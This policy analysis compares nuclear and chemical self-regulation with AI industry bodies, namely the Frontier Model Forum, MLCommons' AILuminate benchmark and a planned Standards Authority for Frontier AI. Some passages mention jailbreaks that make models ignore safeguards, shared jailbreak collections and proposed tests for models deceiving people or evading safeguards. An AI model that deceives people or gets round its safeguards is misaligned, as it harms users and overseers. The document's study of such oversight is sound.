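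American nuclear plants produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and have averaged about 90% since the early 2000s. In its part of the NRC's 2026 report, INPO says that unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer, safety systems are more reliable and far fewer plants receive low grades. The grades are weak evidence, because INPO awards them. Output is also an imperfect measure of safety, since utilities have a commercial reason to keep their reactors running.

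Nobody can confidently separate INPO's contribution from the NRC's. Every American nuclear plant answers to both, so there is no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Even *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the industry's lobby group NEI, credits the utilities, a strong NRC and INPO together.

INPO seems to have done work that the NRC would otherwise have had to do. In 1982 the NRC cut back inspections by its own special teams because INPO had started similar ones, and GAO reports that the staff in charge of the NRC's inspections found INPO's more comprehensive. The NRC also had lapses. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing at one or more of at least 62 plants. If the government's inspectors were that lax, something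 else must explain part of the industry's improvement.

However, INPO was also visiting these plants and had not closed those gaps either. It did not start a dedicated programme to check the integrity of reactor cooling systems until 2003, after leaks had corroded parts that hold in the reactor's pressure. INPO probably deserves substantial credit for finding and spreading better ways to run a plant, but there is little evidence that it could have made the worst utilities adopt them without the NRC.

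### What Responsible Care asked of its members

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme, began in Canada in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

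The American version, as King and Lenox describe it, had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, ranging from emergency planning to the safety of customers who used the chemicals. The codes specified practices rather than results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

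Each company assessed its own progress every year, with no outside check, and sent the result to the trade association with the chief executive's signature. The association preferred to help slow members, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

### Testing whether the code worked

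King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because American factories must report their toxic emissions to a public federal database. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical factories belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The number of these firms in the programme grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and these members owned about a third of the factories.

The first step was to make the emissions comparable. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. A big factory also tends to pollute more than a small one, so they estimated the emissions to expect from a factory of a given size, separately for each branch of the industry and each year:

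expected emissions = α + β₁ × size + β₂ × size²

Size is based on the number of employees, and α, β₁ and β₂ are estimated from the data. A factory's score is the gap between its actual and expected emissions, put on a standard scale. A factory with a positive score is dirtier than others of its kind. King and Lenox averaged the scores of each firm's factories, giving more weight to larger ones, and measured how much the firm's score fell from one year to the next. They compared members with non-members, allowing for differences in size, fame, line of business and how dirty they were at the start.

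Members improved 0.045 points a year less than similar non-members. This difference is small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes, but it was statistically significant. King and Lenox then ran a stricter test, comparing each firm's progress before and after it joined or left. The estimate was still negative but no longer significant, partly because few firms changed status. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that membership sped up improvement, but weaker reason to think that membership slowed it.

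A comparison over time gave a similar result. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than they had before, while members' pace barely changed. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. Across the whole industry, emissions weighted by toxicity fell by almost half over the period.

The slow progress fits King and Lenox's idea of a "smoke screen", in which some weak performers joined for cover. The dirtier firms that joined had more easy improvements to make, so they should have been catching up if they had joined to learn from the best.

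The data do not measure motives, though, and other explanations are possible. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to join, probably because they had reputations to protect. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox also found no rush of dirty firms to join after the programme's first year.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join by looking at pressures on a company's other factories. If strict local rules force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for Dow, but the rules do nothing directly to its plant in Louisiana. Any change at the Louisiana plant is then more likely to come from membership. They followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that members did not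 reduce pollution per employee any more than comparable non-members did. In several versions of the test, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7–9%, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's usual progress. Their final published estimate of the increase was about 15%.

The programme also aimed to reduce accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimates that membership did reduce them in the years before outside certification, a more favourable result than those for pollution. Companies that have accidents lose production and may face lawsuits, so companies have more reason of their own to follow a safety code than a pollution code.

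### What changed when outside auditors arrived

By 2002 the law required about three-quarters of what Responsible Care required, up from 13% in 1988. Quality Digest reports that performance had levelled off in some areas and outsiders were calling for independent oversight, although members argued fiercely over whether to accept it. In response to publicity that year about the pollution findings in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association pointed out that it had already replaced the old codes with a new management system.

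Compulsory certification began in 2005. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that every member had to pass audits by an accredited outside firm by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. The auditors checked that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress, but did not require any particular level of emissions.

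That paper was an early draft, and it found that emissions from members' plants fell after certification. The finished study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. It compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after 2005, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used a similar method on 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

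Certification could have had small benefits that these results did not detect, and the results do not show that outside auditing fails in general. The association modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, and the 2013 draft cites two careful studies in which factories certified to that standard cut pollution more than others. But King and Lenox had hoped that outside verification would expose weak members and allow the association to penalise them, and there is little sign that it did. The American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, still requires the audits.

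### Why INPO had more power over its members

INPO's inspectors directly observe the performance they want to improve. People who have run reactors watch a crew handle a simulated emergency and can judge how well it does. By contrast, an auditor who confirms that a chemical company has a system for managing pollution may learn very little about how much the company pollutes.

The two programmes also treated poor performers differently. A utility with a bad grade faced more visits, higher insurance premiums and the disapproval of every other chief executive in the industry, while a chemical company that made slow progress got an offer of help. Both industries had federal regulators, but only the nuclear regulator had agreed to read the self-regulator's reports, and it could close a plant in a day. The Environmental Protection Agency had no comparable role in Responsible Care.

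Nuclear utilities also had less to lose by helping one another. They were few, and most sold electricity in their own territories, so a utility could lend its best engineers to another without losing customers to it. Chemical companies were more numerous and competed in the same markets. Frontier labs are few, like the utilities, but they are direct rivals, so they have more reason to keep their methods from one another and to use a competitor's bad grade against it.

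INPO's officials told GAO that their system depends on secrecy. They argued that if the reports were public, plant staff would be less candid and utilities would become defensive and aim only to meet the legal minimum. A federal court accepted a version of this argument in 1990, when it ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO's reports on safety incidents from a public-interest group. The argument is plausible, although Philadelphia Electric's executives were defensive even in private.

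Secrecy also kept the public from learning about hazards. Over two years the NRC dropped about 12 safety notices because INPO had already warned the industry. One was about valves that could leak and disable a safety system. INPO's warnings reached the utilities but, unlike the NRC's notices, were not public. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

The chemical programme also gave outsiders little access to its workings. It had a Public Advisory Panel, but The Online Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics*, written by a critic of the industry, reports that the panel was gone by 2000 and that its replacement was gone by 2006. Economists could show that Responsible Care was failing to cut pollution because the law required every large factory to publish its emissions, whether or not it had joined. INPO's grades remain secret, so economists cannot run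 the same kind of test on them, and much of the case for INPO rests on its own account and on what people in the industry told Rees.

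## The Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which six of the largest American AI developers work together on safety. It publishes guidance on the most serious risks from frontier models, pays for research and runs a private channel for members to warn one another of threats. MLCommons is a broader consortium of companies and universities that builds shared tests for AI. Its safety test, AILuminate, publicly grades models, including models from companies that help pay for it.

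### Who controls the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and the Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta were joining. It is a 501(c)(6), the category of American non-profit that most trade associations use, although according to its *Our mission* it does no lobbying. A company must build or run frontier models at scale to join. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a lab can qualify without having the best model. xAI and the Chinese labs are not members.

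Each member of the Frontier Model Forum appoints one director. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, one from each company, and no outsiders. If each director has one vote, the four founders can outvote Amazon and Meta, and any three companies can block a decision that needs a majority. Four of the six directors work in policy or public affairs, and none is a safety researcher.

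The Forum's first tax return counted directors who worked for its member companies as independent. The return covers July 2023 to June 2024 and is available on Siviq, a website that republishes American non-profits' filings. It lists five voting directors, four of them independent. Those four represented Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted as independent because the form's test is, roughly, whether a director takes money from the organisation, and the Forum did not pay them. The fifth was apparently Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director and the only one of the five who did not work for a member.

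In *Our purpose*, written around the launch of the Frontier Model Forum, the founders promised an advisory board of outsiders with a range of backgrounds to help guide strategy. The board would have had no vote. The Forum was still promising a global advisory board in 2024, but by September 2026 it had dropped the promise from its website, and its annual report mentions no such board.

Members' fees pay for the Forum. It collected $2 million in dues in its first year and spent about $1 million, including $202,000 on lawyers and $165,000 on advertising. Meserole started in October 2023, and the next employee arrived the following March. Revenue reached $3 million in the 2025 financial year. The Forum does not publish its fees, but $500,000 per member would fit both years, with four members paying in the first and six in the second. The first year's accounts also show exactly $500,000 still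 owed to the Forum, which would match one unpaid fee.

If the fees are equal, a member that left would take a sixth of the budget with it. New members must promise at least three years of funding, which gives the Forum some protection. Any of the others could also replace the lost $500,000, which is trivial for companies of their size. A departing member would do more damage by withdrawing its engineers and information, because the Forum has few engineers and little information of its own.

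### Guidance for labs, by labs

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports as of September 2026. Most concern frontier AI frameworks, in which a lab states which dangerous capabilities it will look for in its models, what level of each would be too high, and what it will do if a model exceeds that level. Four of the technical reports cover, in turn, how to assess capabilities, where to set the thresholds, which safeguards to apply and how to use outside assessors. The fifth, from February 2026, applies the approach to cyberattacks.

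The biological work is an example of how the Forum operates. Its staff hosted a working group of biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies, which met every two months. One resulting brief described an emerging agreement among companies about when a model's biological abilities call for more testing or stronger safeguards. Another sorted test results into those that labs should publish, those they should show only to trusted experts, and those they should keep to themselves.

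The companies drew up these categories themselves, and a lab that follows the brief still decides which category a result belongs in. There are good reasons not to publish a detailed account of how a model helped someone grow a virus, but the same categories could also cover a result that is merely embarrassing.

The Forum has also published a first version of a common scale for rating the severity of a "jailbreak," a reproducible way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It is taking public comments on the scale until December 21, 2026. Executives from five members praised the scale in the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, and Meta was the only member not quoted.

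Shared guidance can be useful even if nobody enforces it. A new lab can copy a method instead of inventing one, and a regulator can see what the leading companies consider normal. But the companies that write the guidance would also have to follow it, so they have little reason to include anything that one of the six would find very difficult.

### The AI Safety Fund

In late 2023, the four founders and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund, which has $12 million to pay for research outside the companies. The donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has long funded research on AI risk.

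A first round of grants totalled $4 million and went to 12 recipients for work on biological evaluations, other dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI. A second round in November 2025 totalled more than $5.2 million and went to 11 recipients. The average grant rose from about $330,000 to over $470,000, enough to pay a small team for a year or two but not to train a frontier model.

One grantee, the non-profit SecureBio, built the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus research. Many include photographs or microscope images, so a model cannot answer them just by recalling a textbook. SecureBio reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94% of the expert virologists who tried questions in their own specialities. The grantee was able to publish this alarming result about a founder's product. Another grantee,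 Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, which it planned to release only after checking whether they would help an attacker.

At first the fund had an outside manager, the Meridian Institute, a non-profit that specialises in bringing opposing parties together. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing down, and the Forum took over the fund. The companies' representatives now oversee the organisation that hands out the grants. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to research. A researcher who wants to study whether the labs keep their promises, for example, might reasonably expect less support than one who wants to build a biology test. There is no public evidence that the Forum has refused to fund research because it would scrutinise the labs, but Meridian's departure removed the main protection against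 that.

### What members tell one another

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share sensitive information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds: weaknesses in models, such as new jailbreaks; attempts by outsiders to break into models or manipulate them; and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with a biological weapon. If one company's staff discover a way around their safeguards, they can warn the other five before attackers try it on them.

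The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members used the channel to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also used it to develop guidance and test data for questions that both a legitimate scientist and an attacker might ask. The Forum planned a trial with AI companies that were not members.

The update gives no number of warnings, no dates and no example of a flaw that a member fixed because of one. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a jailbreak would help attackers, but publishing the number of warnings would reveal nothing sensitive. Without that number, outsiders cannot judge whether members use the channel every day or only occasionally. Members could also be sharing harmless discoveries and withholding those that would embarrass them or help a rival. INPO's warnings to nuclear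 plants were also confidential, but its own inspectors visited the plants and could find what an operator had left out, whereas the Forum depends on what its members volunteer.

### What it tells governments

The Forum submitted five formal comments to the US government between September 2024 and March 2026. Four concerned technical guidance from NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, or from the AI office within NIST that became CAISI. Their subjects included chemical and biological risks and the security of AI agents. The other responded to the White House's request in early 2025 for ideas for a national AI plan.

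Members answered the same request separately and made bigger demands. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train models on copyrighted material. Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports and more government testing of models for national security threats. A body with a rule against lobbying can leave such requests to its members and does not have to settle their disagreements.

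The Forum still takes part in policy discussions under this rule. In June 2026, Meserole told a subcommittee of the House of Representatives that he would not advocate specific measures (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He then advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information "rather than creating entirely new channels". He also asked for clear guidance on what competitors may tell one another under antitrust and export law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to an agency. These requests are reasonable, but a lobbyist for the six companies could have made them too.

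Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, is a clearer case of the Forum and its members asking for the same thing. The labs object when foreign rivals do it on a large scale against their terms of service. OpenAI wrote to a House committee about it on February 12, 2026, and on February 23 Anthropic published its own account and the Forum published a brief. In June, Meserole told Congress that any effort to protect critical infrastructure would be ineffective without action on distillation, because a copied model has the original's abilities but not its safeguards. The argument has some merit, but stopping distillation would also protect the members' sales.

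The members agree less about how closely they should work together. In September 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said each company was responsible for the safety of its own technology and distanced himself from calls for a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). By then, three other members were planning a separate standards authority.

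### No tests and no penalties

The Forum funds people who build tests and advises labs on how to run them, but it does not claim to test its members' models. Each lab evaluates its own models or chooses who will. With $3 million a year, the Forum could not do much testing even if its members wanted it to.

The Frontier Model Forum's entry requirements are its nearest equivalent to a code of conduct. Its *Membership* requires a company to publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks and to publish guidelines for dealing with them. The company must also show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release, and support outside research, including third-party evaluations. It has to satisfy the Forum on these points when it applies, but the Forum has published no procedure for checking again later and no penalty for a member that stops complying. If the Forum can expel members, the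 six companies on its board would presumably have to expel one of themselves.

### Did members behave better?

The best available data on the members' conduct concern promises they made to the White House. In July 2023 seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. They promised, for example, to have people attack their models in search of flaws, to share information about risks, to label AI-made images and sound, and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers a thief could use to run a copy of the model. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House set up no system to check whether the companies complied.

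Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the first thorough attempt to find out. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and searched for answers in material that each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

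The average score was about 53%. The six members of the Forum took the top six places:

| Company | Score | Signed the commitments | Joined the Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | July 2023 | July 2023 |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | July 2023 | July 2023 |
| Google | 76.7% | July 2023 | July 2023 |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | July 2023 | July 2023 |
| Amazon | 66.7% | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| Meta | 66.7% | July 2023 | May 2024 |
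| IBM (highest outside the Forum) | 53.3% | September 2023 | – |
| Inflection | 36.7% | July 2023 | – |
| Apple (lowest) | 13.3% | July 2024 | – |

Forum members averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9%, but their scores for individual companies fit the lower figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest on this commitment, with two of three points each. Meta, also a Forum member, scored zero.

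The study does not establish that the Forum made its members behave better, partly because the Forum admits companies that already follow many of the practices that earn points in the study. A company that has published its safety guidelines and supports outside evaluations will score well on questions about public reporting and testing, whether or not it joins the Forum. These entry rules make the Forum look better, whereas Responsible Care looked worse because dirtier chemical firms were more likely to take part.

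The dates also make it unlikely that the Forum's guidance explains the gap. Wang and colleagues note that the Forum wrote its technical reports partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments. But the first of these reports came out in April 2025, and the members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025, both after the study's cut-off. By the end of 2024 the Forum had produced only eight short briefs, and Amazon and Meta had been members for about seven months.

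The effect of membership is also hard to separate from other differences between the companies. All six members were among the first seven companies to sign the commitments. Inflection, the only one of the seven outside the Forum, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, so its low score is weak evidence that membership matters. Many of the later signatories were in other businesses. Salesforce and Palantir mostly sell software to organisations, so a question about guarding the weights of a frontier model hardly applies to them.

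The study measures what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. A company with excellent security could score zero if it kept its practices secret. Large labs under constant scrutiny have more reason to publish and more staff to write the documents.

Companies earned one of the 30 points largely by belonging to the Forum, because one of the promises to the White House was to take part in a body that shares information about risks. The founders announced the Forum only days after making that promise. The members would still lead comfortably without this point, so it explains very little of the gap. A better test, which nobody has published, would score Amazon and Meta before and after they joined and compare the change with that of similar companies that stayed out, much as King and Lenox did for chemical firms.

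### How MLCommons grades a model

MLCommons was founded in 2020 to measure the speed of AI hardware. Its MLPerf tests let buyers compare competing chips, and the companies that submit results check one another's entries. They have good reason to check carefully, because a rival's false result could cost them sales. MLCommons has more than 125 members, including chipmakers, software companies and universities. Many of them don't build frontier models, and MLCommons depends much less on any single lab than the Forum does.

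In late 2023 MLCommons started a working group on AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part alongside academics, and Google and other companies funded a testing platform. The group released the first full version of AILuminate, its safety benchmark, in December 2024.

AILuminate measures how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to a dangerous or improper request. It covers 12 categories of hazard:

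- physical harm: violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons that kill indiscriminately
- other harm to people or their rights: non-violent crime, hate, defamation, invasion of privacy and theft of intellectual property
- content that is acceptable only in some settings: sexual material and specialised advice, for example on health or law

A written standard defines what counts as an unacceptable answer in each category. MLCommons commissioned about 24,000 prompts. Developers can practise on half of them, while MLCommons keeps the other half secret and uses it for the official grade.

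A group of other AI models judges whether each answer breaks the standard, because having people read 12,000 answers from every model would cost too much. Developers do not get access to these judges, which makes it harder to tune a chatbot to score well with them. The judges make mistakes, and a model that phrases things unusually could get a better or worse grade than it deserves.

The grade depends mainly on a comparison with a reference score, which MLCommons derived from small models that anyone can download. Suppose the reference produces unacceptable answers 2% of the time. The grades would then work like this:

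| Grade | Rule | Unacceptable answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.1%, whatever the reference | under 0.1% |
| Very good | less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | up to one and a half times the reference | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | up to three times the reference | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | more than three times the reference | over 6% |

A "good" model is therefore about as safe as the better small models of 2024, which is not a demanding target. No model was "excellent" in the first results. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models were "very good", while OpenAI's GPT-4o and the largest of Meta's Llama models were "good". Only OLMo, a research model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, was "poor".

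MLCommons published these grades by name, although some of the companies were paying for the work. It guards against favouring them mainly by running the official test itself, with the same prompts for everyone, which funders cannot see in advance. To get special treatment, a funder would have to persuade MLCommons to falsify a result or leave it out.

Funders have more influence earlier, when the benchmark is designed. Their employees sat in the working group that chose the hazards, wrote the standard and set the grade boundaries. Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons, was a Google engineer. Companies that help design a benchmark can make it easier for everyone without seeing the test questions, and the academics in the group were the main check on this.

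AILuminate's first version also left out much of what worries people about frontier models. Each test was a single typed question in English, with no follow-up. The benchmark did not measure whether an answer about a weapon was accurate enough to help anyone build one, or what a model might do when working for hours as an agent. In 2025 MLCommons added French and then a draft test using common jailbreaks. Most of the models it tested were less safe under those jailbreaks.

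A company with a bad grade pays no fine and can keep selling its model, but MLCommons can embarrass it in front of customers, who may choose a competitor with a better grade. That pressure works best on companies that sell to banks or hospitals, which have their own reasons to avoid an offensive or dangerous chatbot. It is much weaker when a model helps a customer commit a crime, because that customer doesn't object to a "poor" grade.

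## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a self-regulatory body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to write safety standards for the most capable AI models. On September 24, 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had originally wanted the federal government to oversee it, as the SEC oversees FINRA.

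As of early December 2026, there was no confirmed launch and no named chief executive. One news aggregator put the launch in October, but neither the companies nor any major news outlet appears to have confirmed this.

### The June order and an unpublished framework

The Trump administration mostly left AI companies alone until spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could exploit software flaws at an unprecedented pace. Officials then drafted an order under which labs would voluntarily show the government their models before release. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reports that one version allowed up to 90 days for this, while some companies wanted closer to 14. Trump called off the signing on May 21 because he thought the order "could've been a blocker". *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), citing The Washington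 Post, adds that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks had each spoken to Trump since the previous evening.

Trump signed a revised order on June 2 that cut the maximum period of early government access to 30 days. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access to a model before they release it to "trusted partners", selected outsiders who get it early. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. The review does not cover biological weapons or deception by AI. The order does not mention CAISI, although officials must consult its parent agency,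 NIST.

The order left the terms of this access to a separate framework, due within 60 days. The White House's cybersecurity office sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three jointly submitted edits, according to the Data Privacy and Security Insider. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports only that they gave feedback on a draft. On August 3 the White House said it had met the deadline, but it did not publish the framework, so outsiders cannot tell which of the labs' suggestions it accepted.

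Officials went through the framework with invited companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants would get the details. Some of the details soon leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Models under review stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, so no single agency is responsible for it.

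Many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework. Critics worry that the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Agencies often consult the firms they are about to oversee, because those firms understand the technology best. In this case, three companies commented on rules that their smaller competitors could not read.

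### What Hassabis proposed

In June the government, acting without a framework, abruptly imposed export controls on Anthropic. Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return. OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted. Both companies thought the government's demands were excessive, according to a Bloomberg story republished by Claims Journal (2026). A regulator with predictable rules now looked more attractive to them.

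Demis Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on July 14, while he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. He had left that job by August 6. In the proposal, he calls on the United States to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would need to hire first-rate engineers and pay for large amounts of computing.

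The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that met their thresholds would count as frontier-class. Labs would at first share such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, as well as signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market. The same rule could apply to foreign and open models, but less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

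The body would initially write its tests in consultation with the labs. Eventually it should create its own "held-out" tests, which the labs would not see. Hassabis does not say whether this change must come before the tests become compulsory. If it came later, the labs would help write the tests that determine whether they may sell their models.

Under the proposal, the board "includes independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives", who could be a minority. Press accounts often describe the board as having an independent majority. That claim comes from Axios' interview with Hassabis, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, and also appears in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Hassabis may well favour an independent majority, but the document that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed that week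 does not mention one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in June for a stronger arrangement, in which a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration would have the power to block unsafe models.

### How the government dropped out

For a few weeks the administration seemed likely to agree to some version of this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and by mid-July the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. It was still unclear who would fund the regulator or what tests it would run. Officials later circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

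The draft never won enough support inside the administration. Zuckerberg had called Trump in the week of August 17 to raise concerns about a national regulator, according to a Politico report cited in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was also publicly sceptical. By early September, officials were weighing two industry-run options, a FINRA-style body and a voluntary scheme like the Motion Picture Association's film ratings.

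The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved, according to Wallstreetcn journalist 李's Chinese summary of The Information's September report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The three companies were already in talks. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that these began before September 12, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on September 15.

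Going ahead without the government made the body easier to start but removed the only party that could make membership compulsory. The threat of regulation, which usually makes a self-regulator's members comply, is fairly weak here. Trump has called fears about AI "a hoax" and insisted that the industry could "self police", according to The National's *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force* (2026). Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows the FINRA model as a supervisor, but Trump's announcement of his appointment in October did not mention supervising the labs' new body. The labs still have some reason to fear the government, which could repeat the sudden restrictions of June.

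### What the Authority would do

The Authority would have four main jobs, according to 李:

- supporting outside organisations that test models before release
- writing rules on how labs report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how labs should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certifying external auditors

The work on existing promises could be the most useful. The labs have promised, for example, to protect their model weights, but such a general promise is hard to check. A standard could specify who may have access to the weights, how the lab must record each use and what an auditor should try to steal to test the lab's security. Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a Bengali account of the plan, reports that the companies want standards specific enough to test. Responsible Care's early codes were too vague to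 test.

The Authority would also set the benchmarks used to decide which models need an assessment. The first round would probably exclude Meta and many developers of open models, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The founders have not decided who can join. Until they do, three companies would be defining a "frontier model" for competitors that have no vote. Some people in the industry fear that the standards will become a barrier to entry.

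The working group has discussed candidates for chief executive and chair, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded the non-profit evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Prothom Alo reported that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, but the group had not formally contacted everyone on the list.

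A chief executive with connections in both parties might protect the Authority from a change of government, but would do little to make it independent of the labs. That depends more on who can dismiss the chief executive. Christiano is a respected safety researcher, but he would advise on standards for OpenAI while serving on its foundation's board.

### Who would test the models

The three companies have not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. If it only wrote standards and certified auditors, it would depend on tests run by others. Some members of the working group want the Authority to run tests in addition to CAISI's, because they doubt CAISI has the resources to keep up with frontier models. The group has not worked out how the two bodies would divide the work.

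CAISI has some access to models. NIST announced in early May that major tech companies would share unreleased models for national security and safety tests. Gold and Holmes note that the announcement later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. The department also tested GPT-5.6 before its public release. But the government's earlier testers relied heavily on the developers. A former federal official told CyberScoop there had been "a lot of hand holding", with companies explaining what they expected their own models to do.

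CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Chris Fall resigned as director in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). Arvind Raman was to succeed him (Mullick, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief*, 2026).

The size of CAISI's shortfall is hard to judge because the accounts of the working group's doubts do not include figures for CAISI's staff or budget. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), OpenAI's policy paper described CAISI as having the core expertise to build on. Both views could be right if CAISI has good people but too few of them. The labs have an interest in whether CAISI is judged too weak, because one solution would be to move testing into a body that they control. Another would be for Congress to give CAISI more money.

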